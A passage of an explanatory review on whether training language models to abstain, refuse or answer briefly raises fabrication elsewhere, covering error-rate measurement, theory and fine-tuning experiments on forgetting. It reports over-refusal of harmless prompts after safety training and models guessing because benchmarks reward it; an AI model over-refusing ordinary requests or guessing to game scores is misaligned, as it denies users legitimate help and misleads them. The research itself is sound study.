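# Does training language models to abstain or answer briefly increase fabrication elsewhere?

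## The claim, the terms and how a side effect would be measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models sometimes state things as fact without any basis, such as a birthday, a court ruling or a quotation. To reduce this, developers train models to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer. They also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and to reply in a few words or in a fixed format that other software can read. One worry is that, as a side effect, a model trained to abstain or answer briefly in some situations may invent more in others.

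The evidence on this question includes mathematical arguments, fine-tuning experiments, studies of models' internal activity and comparisons of released models, but not all of it tests the same claim. Researchers use "hallucination" for at least three different quantities, and the same training can raise one of the two most common error rates while lowering the other.

### Kinds of training

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe two stages in training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of language from a very large collection of text. It learns, for example, that "Paris" is likely to follow "The capital of France is". Post-training then refines the model, often to reduce false statements. In supervised fine-tuning, a common post-training method, developers pair prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model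 to make those answers more probable, so it can learn very different things depending on the pairs.

| What the training teaches | Sample prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | How do I keep a basil plant alive indoors? | Stand it on a sunny windowsill, water it when the top of the soil feels dry, and pinch off the flowers. |
| Abstention | What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | I don't know. |
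| Safety refusal | Write a program that steals saved passwords. | I can't help with that. |
| Calibration | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. Confidence: 80% |
| Short answers | What is the capital of France? | Paris |
| A fixed form | Fill in ssid, securityProtocol and bandwidth for the network OfficeNetSecure, WPA2-Enterprise, 1300 Mbps. | {"ssid": "OfficeNetSecure", "securityProtocol": "WPA2-Enterprise", "bandwidth": "1300 Mbps"} |

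Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information. Safety refusal means declining because the request looks harmful, whatever the model knows. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for both and lists three grounds for it (a defective question, a gap in the model's knowledge, or a conflict with human values). *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two more clearly. A model that refuses on safety grounds may be able to comply, while a model that abstains lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Because usage varies, an experiment on "refusal training" may concern either behaviour, and a result for one does not carry over to the other without further evidence.

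To build abstention data, developers first have to find out what the model knows. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the initial model answers it correctly and unknown otherwise. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use a stricter test. They ask the model each question repeatedly, with different worked examples in the prompt, and keep only the questions it always or never gets right. An unfamiliar example is a training example whose answer the pretrained model does not know. One method in the survey by Wen and colleagues replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tunes on the result. The target answers on unfamiliar examples may set the model's default response, which is the kind of answer it gives when a new question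 is also unfamiliar.

Abstention training can make a model abstain on questions it could have answered correctly, which is called false abstention. A fair count of false abstentions excludes questions the model could not have answered. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does this by counting only questions that the same model has already answered correctly under favourable conditions.

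Calibration training teaches a model to state its confidence as a number instead of making a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 in 100 of the answers it marks "80%" are right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, set the target confidence for an answer by sampling 50 answers to the question and averaging the share that were right with the particular answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds in 30 of 50 tries, a correct answer gets the target (0.6 + 1)/2, or 80%, and a wrong one gets 30%. Good calibration alone is not enough for a model to decide when to abstain. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated on average, but its stated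 confidence does not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

Short-answer training changes the length of the target. In *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026), the training answers average about 30 tokens (words or fragments of words), while the starting models' answers to general instructions average about 340. Fixed-form training changes the target's format. The network example in the table comes from a form-filling test in *Unmask the State* (2026), but the same pair could be used for training. Its form is a schema, a machine-readable form with named fields that the model must fill. Some schemas allow an escape value, such as "unknown" or "no evidence", while others make every field compulsory and offer no escape value.

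### Four claims and several meanings of "elsewhere"

The worry breaks up into separate claims, and any of them could be true while the rest are false.

- Abstention training raises the number of false answers a model gives to questions outside the training set.
- Safety-refusal training raises the number of false answers to harmless factual questions.
- Short-answer training makes a model invent more, most plausibly when someone later asks it for a long answer.
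- Fixed forms make a model invent entries for fields it has no information to fill.

The claim about forms is also ambiguous, because forms can lead a model to fabricate in two ways. A compulsory field can prompt fabrication when the model fills it in, because it leaves no room for "I don't know". Training on thousands of completed forms can also teach the model that fields always get filled. An experiment that gives a model a form without training it further tests only the first effect.

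"Elsewhere" is just as vague. Suppose developers train a model to say "I don't know" about obscure athletes. Elsewhere could mean other questions about athletes that were not in the training data, or less closely related topics, such as chemistry or case law. It could also mean long answers. A biography contains dozens of separate claims, and a model that has learned to abstain on a whole question has not necessarily learned to leave out one doubtful date. The model could also invent a value for a required field in a schema, where "I don't know" may not fit.

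An abstention can itself contain a fabrication. In the study by Lim and colleagues, a model was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but the model replied that it was a trick question and that neither man had children. The researchers had pushed the model's internal activity towards abstention and had not fine-tuned it, so the reply is not evidence about training. It does illustrate a measurement problem, because a tally that records only whether the model abstained would not count the false statement about the two men.

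### Three things called hallucination

Fabrication here means a specific claim that a model states as fact without any basis in its knowledge or input. Researchers use "hallucination" more broadly for false or unsupported output, and the term's meaning varies between studies.

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and their main examples are false answers to questions the model cannot answer. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. To measure hallucination in this sense, one would ask a model questions beyond its knowledge and count how often it answers anyway.

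Kaplan and colleagues use the word to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Such an answer is a result of forgetting. A model that forgets a fact and confidently states a false one does fabricate, and knowing the cause doesn't help the user. But the cause determines whether the finding supports the claim. If every kind of fine-tuning erases some facts, a rise in wrong answers after abstention training is not evidence of an effect specific to abstention.

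A third measure compares the output with the input. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) shows models a social-media post with 870 replies but none of the replies' text, and asks what people are saying. Any concrete description of the mood is a fabrication, because nothing in the input supports it. The test doesn't depend on general knowledge, so a model could do well on it and badly on obscure biographies, or the reverse.

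An answer can also be false without being fabricated. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or with the input, and separates it from factual error. Its example is a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer was out of date, but it was consistent with the model's training data. Automatic grading adds further errors. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that exact matching can reject a valid answer because its wording is missing from the reference list. This is a particular risk when the training under study changes how answers are worded.

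### Two error rates

Even with the definition fixed, the result can depend on the denominator. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After abstention training, it gets 30 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 45. Wrong answers have fallen from 40% to 25% of all questions, but risen from 40% to about 45% of the questions it attempted.

The error rate per question divides wrong answers by all questions asked. It falls from 40/100 to 25/100, or from 40% to 25%. The error rate per attempt divides wrong answers by the questions the model chose to answer. It rises from 40/100 to 25/55, or from 40% to about 45%. Coverage, the share of questions the model attempts, connects them:

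error rate per question = coverage × error rate per attempt

Here that is 0.55 × 0.4545 = 0.25. Both rates appear in the literature, sometimes under the same name. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, calls the rate per question the "hallucination rate", while Terven and colleagues report the rate per attempt as "selective risk". *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that fail to give the right answer, including abstentions. On that measure the same model goes from 100% to 25/70, or 36%.

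So it would be true to say either that hallucination fell by more than a third or that it rose, depending on whether errors are counted in total or per attempt. The rate per attempt can rise without any new fabrication. Suppose the model gives exactly the answers it gave before, except that it now withholds 45 of them, of which 30 were right and 15 wrong. The 25 remaining errors are all old ones, and they make up a larger share of the answers only because the model has withheld so many correct ones. As long as the remaining answers stay the same, the rate per attempt rises whenever the withheld answers were wrong less often than the model's answers as a whole. Here they were wrong 33% of the time, against 40% overall. If the model had withheld 45 answers at random, the expected rate would have stayed at 40%, and if it had withheld all 40 wrong answers and 5 right ones, the rate would have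 dropped to zero. The rise to 45% therefore comes from poor choices about when to abstain, and half of the questions the model used to answer correctly are now false abstentions.

The same totals can also conceal new errors.

| Before training | After: no new errors | After: 15 new errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 right | 30 right, 30 abstentions | 30 right, 15 wrong, 15 abstentions |
| 40 wrong | 25 wrong, 15 abstentions | 10 wrong, 30 abstentions |
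| **Total after training** | **30 right, 25 wrong, 45 abstentions** | **30 right, 25 wrong, 45 abstentions** |

In the right-hand column, the model has become worse on 15 questions it used to answer correctly, but both error rates are the same as in the middle column. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish the cases. A study that reports one rate without the coverage, or both rates without tracking individual questions, can't show which case occurred. Zero errors also prove little, because a model that abstains on every question makes no errors, and its error rate per attempt is undefined.

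### What would count as evidence

A result supports the claim if it includes a matched control and a measurement outside the trained task. A matched control is a model fine-tuned in the same way except for the one feature under test. A before-and-after comparison is not enough, because fine-tuning changes many things at once. A dispute about a different trait, warmth, illustrates the problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported that models trained for warmth had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects that the training data, rather than the tone, may account for such losses, and adds a control trained on the same data without the warm rewriting.

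Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) give a fuller example of the design in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They study whether training on a narrow kind of bad answer produces bad behaviour in general, a question with the same structure as the one about abstention. For 12 of their 13 training sets, they fine-tune a second model on the same prompts, with the same settings and random seed, and change only the answers. They then drop every test item whose subject matches the training set. They also measure general capability and coherence separately, to avoid mistaking a loss of competence for a new habit.

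Finding a matched control is harder for abstention than this suggests. If the abstention-trained model is trained to answer "I don't know" to each unfamiliar question, its control must be trained on something else. Correct answers are the obvious choice, but they teach the control facts it did not know, and Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which that kind of training raised the risk of hallucination. The abstaining model could then fabricate less than its control only because the control had got worse. Leaving out the unfamiliar questions avoids this problem but makes the training set smaller or different. The best design would include both controls, along with the original model. For short answers, the natural control is trained on the same facts and questions with long answers, though this also means training it on far more text.

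A test outside the trained task has to match the specific claim. If the claim is that brevity training increases fabrication in long answers, even a large effect on short trivia questions cannot settle it. If the claim is about required fields, the test has to include fields that the model cannot honestly fill. It should also include fields that the model can fill, to detect whether it has started leaving everything blank.

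## Theoretical reasons to expect a side effect

Researchers have offered three main reasons why training might encourage fabrication. Fine-tuning can teach a model to imitate people who know things the model doesn't. Each training example also changes the model's responses to similar prompts. Finally, most tests give a guess a higher expected score than an abstention. However, the most direct prediction from this theory is that training a model to say "I don't know" would make it abstain too often. Predicting more fabrication requires further assumptions.

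### Imitating someone with different knowledge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the imitation argument in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, or network of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into output. Suppose a training example answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi". If the model already has that fact, it learns to output facts it has stored. But if another example answers "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with "Solo", and the model has never come across the title, it learns to answer without a stored fact, even though the answer in the example is correct.

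Goldberg (2023) restates the argument in an essay and adds a step. A model trained on an answer it does not know may memorise that question and answer, which does no harm. Or it may generalise, and learn to make up answers to new questions. The essay contains no proof, although Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds". How much a given model memorises or generalises is an empirical question.

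By the same reasoning, training a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can answer teaches it to withhold correct answers. Goldberg's example is a small public model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies. Because the two models have different knowledge, the small one learns to answer questions that only ChatGPT could answer correctly, and it may also learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not. One dataset could therefore cause both fabrication and false abstention.

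The 2021 essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* argues that a model imitating a better-informed person asks for missing information as rarely as that person did, fills the gap with a guess, and then acts as if it had been told. The same would apply to abstention. Suppose a human demonstrator abstains on 10 questions in 100, and the model doesn't know the answers to 40. If the model copies the human's rate, it answers at least 30 questions without knowing the answer.

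In this argument, fabrication comes from a mismatch between the training targets and the model's own knowledge. Developers who test the model first and use "I don't know" only where it fails remove much of that mismatch, so they should see less fabrication. Schulman recommended adding examples that express uncertainty. He thought imitation could teach the model how to express uncertainty but not when, and proposed teaching it when through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that score well.

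The argument applies equally to short answers. "Solo" is a bad training target for a model that has never encountered the film, whether the answer stands alone or appears in a paragraph. Brevity could still matter indirectly, because a one-word target leaves no room for a qualification such as "I think".

### Spillover between similar prompts

Training on one prompt also changes the model's responses to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this effect one training step at a time. For a reply of a single token, the first-order formula is:

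Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

- x is the training prompt, y is its target, and x′ is another prompt whose response we want to track.
- π(· | x′) is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token after x′, and Δ log π is the change in their logarithms after the step.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- G(x, y) is the gap between prediction and target, π(· | x) − e, where e is a list with 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. If the model gives the target a probability of 10%, its entry in G is −0.9, and the minus sign in front of η turns this into an upward push.
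- K(x′, x) measures how similar the two prompts are to the model. It multiplies the derivatives of the model's raw token scores on x′, taken with respect to all its parameters, by the corresponding derivatives on x. It is large when the same parameters affect both prompts in similar ways.
- A(x′) subtracts the average push, weighted by the current probabilities on x′, so that the probabilities still add up to one.

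The approximation drops terms of order η², which are negligible when the learning rate is small. For longer replies, the formula sums the effects of all the target tokens.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the formula with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, the network also becomes more likely to label a 9 as "4", because it processes the two images similarly. The step has almost no effect on how it labels a 0.

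A small example shows what the formula implies for abstention. It assumes that each reply is one token, that two questions share no plausible reply except "I don't know", and that K is a positive number k times the identity matrix. On the second question, the model gives the right answer with probability 60%, a wrong one with 30% and "I don't know" with 10%. On the first question, it also gives "I don't know" with probability 10%. One training step towards "I don't know" on the first question, with ηk = 0.1, raises "I don't know" on the second to about 10.8% and lowers the right answer to 59.5% and the wrong one to 29.7%. Right and wrong answers shrink by the same proportion, so the error rate per attempt stays at one third while the error rate per question falls.

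In a real model K is a full matrix, so raising the probability of one token can also change the probabilities of unrelated tokens. Some wrong answers might become more likely as a result, but the formula doesn't make false answers more likely to gain probability than true ones.

Work on safety refusals supports the prediction about abstention. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals as targets. The models also rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic, like "How to kill a python process". In one model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training. The toxic and toxic-sounding prompts had a high K throughout, as the theory requires. But these results show only that refusal spread, and the researchers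 did not measure false answers to factual questions.

Ren and Sutherland suggest another link between spillover and fabrication, which is that a fine-tuned model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the response to question B. In the supporting experiment, described in Ren's thesis, the researchers fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts and tracked the probability the models assigned to various replies to 500 of them. Rephrasings of the correct target became more probable at first and then less so. The target for a different training question kept becoming more probable throughout training, though more slowly than the correct target. Ren attributes this increase both to the mismatched reply's resemblance to the correct target and to the model also learning that reply as the answer to its own question.

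Ren calls this account hypothetical and limits it to one type of hallucination. The experiment also does not demonstrate fabrication, because a mismatched reply can become much more likely and still be so unlikely that the model never writes it.

If a model trained to abstain repeats "I don't know" elsewhere, it states no false fact. Reuse of facts from training would better explain the claims that training on short answers or forms increases fabrication. For example, a model trained on completed network forms might enter "WPA2-Enterprise" for a network whose security protocol the user never mentioned.

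### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, so a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

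Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charge for mistakes accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the stated threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) The expected score for answering is −0.2 points at 70% confidence and +0.2 at 80%. Raising t to 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty, as in ordinary grading.

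According to the scoring argument, rewarding accuracy alone should make a model guess more, whatever it learned before. If developers first train a model to say "I don't know" and then optimise it for an accuracy benchmark, the second stage works against the first. Fabrication may then rise because of the accuracy reward, and it would be a mistake to attribute the rise to the abstention training. Similarly, when a model fills in a form and the grader gives zero for both "unknown" and a wrong entry, guessing raises the expected score even if the form allows "unknown".

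A fixed penalty for mistakes can also suit one setting and not another. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), methods that use one build in a single attitude to risk and cannot adapt to different users' needs. A model trained with t = 0.5 should answer when it is 60% sure, which may be fine for a quiz but reckless for a drug dose. Its false answers about drugs would come from a threshold that was too low for that use, not from having learned to abstain. Stating the threshold in the prompt does not always solve this. The same paper describes an earlier attempt to train a model this way, in which the model's behavior did not change with the threshold.

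### When abstention training could raise fabrication

A model can abstain without fabricating more elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It abstains often and never fabricates. Abstention training can increase fabrication only if it makes the model answer more often when it lacks knowledge, or if it damages knowledge the model already had.

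The ordinary answers in an abstention dataset could teach the model to guess. Such datasets usually mix "I don't know" with real answers, since otherwise the model might learn to abstain on everything. The model may not know some of those real answers, particularly if developers count a question as known after a single correct reply. A model that knows none of the answers to 1,000 four-option questions will still get about 250 right by chance. Those 250 then go into the training data with their correct answers, and by Schulman's argument they teach guessing. The other 750 teach abstention, so the net effect could go either way. The related "blind guess" hypothesis is that the training targets for unfamiliar examples set the model's default response.

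The model could also learn the wrong cue for abstaining. Goldberg points out that developers can train a model never to answer questions about people, but that this is only a weak proxy for abstaining when it doesn't know. If every "I don't know" in the data follows a question about an obscure athlete, and every chemistry question has an answer, the model could learn to abstain on athletes and answer on chemistry, including chemistry it doesn't know. In terms of the formula, K is small between athletes and chemistry, so little abstention carries over, while answering carries over easily from one chemistry question to another. A narrow cue alone would leave fabrication about chemistry unchanged. Fabrication would rise only if the answered examples also reduced some caution that the model had before training.

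The other possibility is that fine-tuning damages stored facts. It changes parameters that many facts share, and according to the interference account of forgetting, learning new material disrupts old knowledge that overlaps with it. If the model loses a fact but the signal that triggers abstention does not change, the model will confidently give a wrong answer. The damage would count against abstention training only if it exceeded the damage in a matched control.

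Some developers teach abstention with methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This training is meant to make "I don't know" more probable and wrong answers less probable. Ren and Sutherland found a "squeezing effect" in such training. In their simplified one-token model, lowering the probability of one reply always raises the probability of the most probable other reply. If a model's two most probable guesses at a birthday are 3 July and 15 June, penalising the first can make the second more likely. Training the model towards "I don't know" works against this effect, and the theory does not establish which is stronger.

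These causes would leave different patterns in the results, and each suggests a way to check for it.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover of "I don't know" | More abstention on similar questions, including ones the model could answer | Test questions that are less and less similar to the training prompts |
| Answer targets the model doesn't know | More false answers to unfamiliar questions | Remove those targets, keep the abstentions and see whether the rise disappears |
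| A narrow cue for abstaining | Fewer false answers on the trained topic, more on unfamiliar questions elsewhere | Spread the same number of abstentions over many topics |
| Damage to stored facts | New errors on questions the model used to get right | Compare with a control trained on other targets |
| Squeezing | One wrong answer replaces another | Repeat the training without penalising rejected answers |
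| Accuracy-only grading | More guessing whenever the model is unsure | Raise the cost of a wrong answer and see whether guessing falls |

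## Experiments that teach models facts they did not know

Researchers can test two possible causes of increased fabrication, training on unfamiliar answers and damage to stored facts, without training a model to abstain. They fine-tune the model on facts it did not know and check whether it then gives more wrong answers to other questions, which it did in several experiments. Most of these experiments use answers of only a few words, so researchers can also use the control models to see the effect of training on short answers without new facts.

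### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without instruction training, and simple questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?"

To find out whether the model knew an answer, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four levels by how well the model knew the answer.

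| Level | How the model answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
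| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They fine-tuned the model on training sets of a fixed size and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. They trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time it could reproduce every training answer. The training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it already knew.

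### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Stopping training at that point avoided most of the harm from the unknown examples, because leaving them out of the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that stage. After 50 epochs, leaving them out made a large difference, and the more unknown examples a set contained, the more they lowered accuracy.

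A straight line describes the relationship well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. The measured scores were 43.0% at the early stopping point and 38.8% at the end of training. Both predictions are 2.4 points too low, but the predicted fall of 4.2 points matches the measured one.

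Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were missing from the training data, but by at most 6 points, compared with 14 on the trained kinds. Learning unfamiliar answers to "Where is X located?" made the model worse at "Who founded Y?" Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned to answer without a basis in its knowledge, which is Schulman's imitation argument.

They also compared training sets of 6,142 examples, each drawn from a single level. A model trained only on highly known facts scored 40.5% at the early stopping point and 40.0% at the end. A model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and its accuracy on test questions that the original model had always answered correctly dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. Both models were trained on the same number of short answers, so neither the format nor the amount of training explains the gap.

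### The known-facts control

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the design with smaller open models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Their training set contained 8,000 facts that the model always got right and 8,000 that it never did. They kept a separate set of highly known facts only for testing. The questions covered four relations, including the country a place is in and the original language of a book.

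During the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. That accuracy fell as the model learned the new facts and levelled off once it had learned them, finishing at 78.0%. A model trained on the 8,000 known facts alone finished at 95.8%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, finished at 85–86% after the mixed training and at 95–97% after training on known facts. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) also found a gap between training on known and on unknown facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The gap widened with longer training and was smaller in models that had already been through instruction tuning.

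In this setting, the short format alone did not cause the harm. The control model, which saw only known facts, was also trained on thousands of answers of a few words, yet it kept its held-out knowledge. Its training set had half as many examples as the mixed set, but Gekhman and colleagues got the same result with sets of equal size.

This reassurance applies only to facts that the model knew well. On weakly known facts, the accuracy of Kaplan and colleagues' control fell from about 16% to 4–5%, while the model trained on the mixed set stayed near 14%. Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern. After 50 epochs, their model trained on highly known facts answered 8.5% of weakly known questions correctly, compared with 12.2% for their model trained on unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts makes weakly stored ones harder to retrieve. Short answers might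 contribute to this loss, but neither team trained a matched control on long answers.

Both teams also tested only short answers, so their results don't show whether training on short answers increases fabrication in long ones.

Both teams also define hallucination as only the loss of answers the model once had, and Gekhman and colleagues do not separate forgotten facts from stored ones that the model fails to produce. This definition leaves out questions the model could never answer, where it ought to abstain, and these are a large part of the original worry. The fine-tuned models got nearly all of those questions wrong however they were trained, so guessing more often would not have changed the scores.

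### Why the old facts disappear

Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for the loss: imitation (as in Schulman's argument), interference between similar facts, and limited capacity, in which new facts displace old ones.

The researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. In one version the places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and in the other they had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new places ranged from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all of them in both versions. With a million plausible names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many there were. Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels hardly changed the result, so the drop depended on whether the new place names resembled real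 ones rather than on whether the answers did.

The researchers then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of a plausible name with fragments of identifiers. They measured how closely the original model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Each model learned 10,000 new facts.

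| New places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Plausible names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Equal numbers of new facts caused very different amounts of damage, so a simple shortage of capacity doesn't explain these results. The imitation account doesn't explain them well either, because every version trained the model to give answers it did not know.

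The result is weaker evidence against imitation than it appears. The researchers tested the model only on real places it had known, so they could not tell whether it had become more likely to guess about unfamiliar ones. The model might also have learned to guess only when it sees an identifier, which would not affect its answers about Milan. The experiment makes interference the best explanation for lost facts, but it does not show what causes guesses about facts the model never knew.

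### A formula for interference

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues describe the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, which pairs subjects with answers. Inside the model, a subject x has a key k(x), the list of numbers that represents it. An answer y has an output direction u(y). The memory W adds up all the stored pairs, and the score of answer y for subject x is:

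s(y, x) = u(y) · W k(x)

The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject x′ and answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject x by:

change = η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(x′) · k(x)]

- η is the learning rate.
- The first bracket measures how far the step favours answer y. The term ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, so the push weakens as the model learns the new fact.
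- The second bracket is the overlap between the two keys. For keys of length one, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a model scores "Italy" 1 point above "Greece" for Milan, and each training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" would cut this lead by 0.5 if the two cities had identical keys. With a key overlap of 0.7, each step cuts the lead by 0.35, so the model places Milan in Greece after three steps. With an overlap of 0.05, this takes 41 steps.

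A training set has many new places in many countries, so the pushes partly cancel out. What remains grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones:

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

Here m is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and their overlap with the old one, and decrease with the model's initial confidence. The team also found that accuracy fell more on "maybe known" facts (from 64% to 43%) than on highly known ones, which fits the prediction about confidence.

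The formula also ranks the four kinds of name in the table correctly, but it is less accurate when both the number of facts and their similarity change. If the overlap equals the measured similarity of 0.45, S is at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000, for a million identifiers. For 10,000 plausible names, S cannot exceed 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but the model lost at most about 4 points after learning them and 10.3 after learning the names. The formula could hold only if the overlap that causes interference were much smaller for identifiers than the measured similarity. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and the derivation relies on simplifications, such as assuming that no two new facts share an answer.

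### Preventing the loss

Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways to protect old facts. The simpler one is to freeze part of the model, which keeps those parameters unchanged during training. Language models combine attention layers, which pass information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and appear to store many facts. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned the answer format but just 1% of the new facts, and its held-out accuracy was 93.1%. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned the new facts and its held-out accuracy ended at 78.2%, almost the same as with full training. In the larger models, they had to train only a single component of the attention layers to get the same protection. Freezing seems to work because it stops the model from learning new facts, regardless of where it would have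 stored them.

Self-distillation lets the model learn the facts. The researchers first trained it on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture with a penalty for drifting away from the copy's predictions:

loss = error on the training answers + λ × difference from the copy's output probabilities

With λ set to 1, the model learned 93.4% of the new facts and still answered 90.8% of the held-out questions correctly. Methods that limit changes to the parameters reached only 80–83% on the held-out questions. Under the associative-memory account, this is because interference changes the scores of competing answers. The penalty holds those scores in place, whereas a limit on parameter changes applies regardless of which old facts are at risk.

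The team also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over three epochs, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the net loss from ordinary fine-tuning was about six questions. A few epochs of training on realistic data reduced accuracy far less than repeated training on unfamiliar facts did.

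### False confidence and new people

Models can be confidently wrong before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on invented biographies of 64,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then tested the model on people who were not in its training data.

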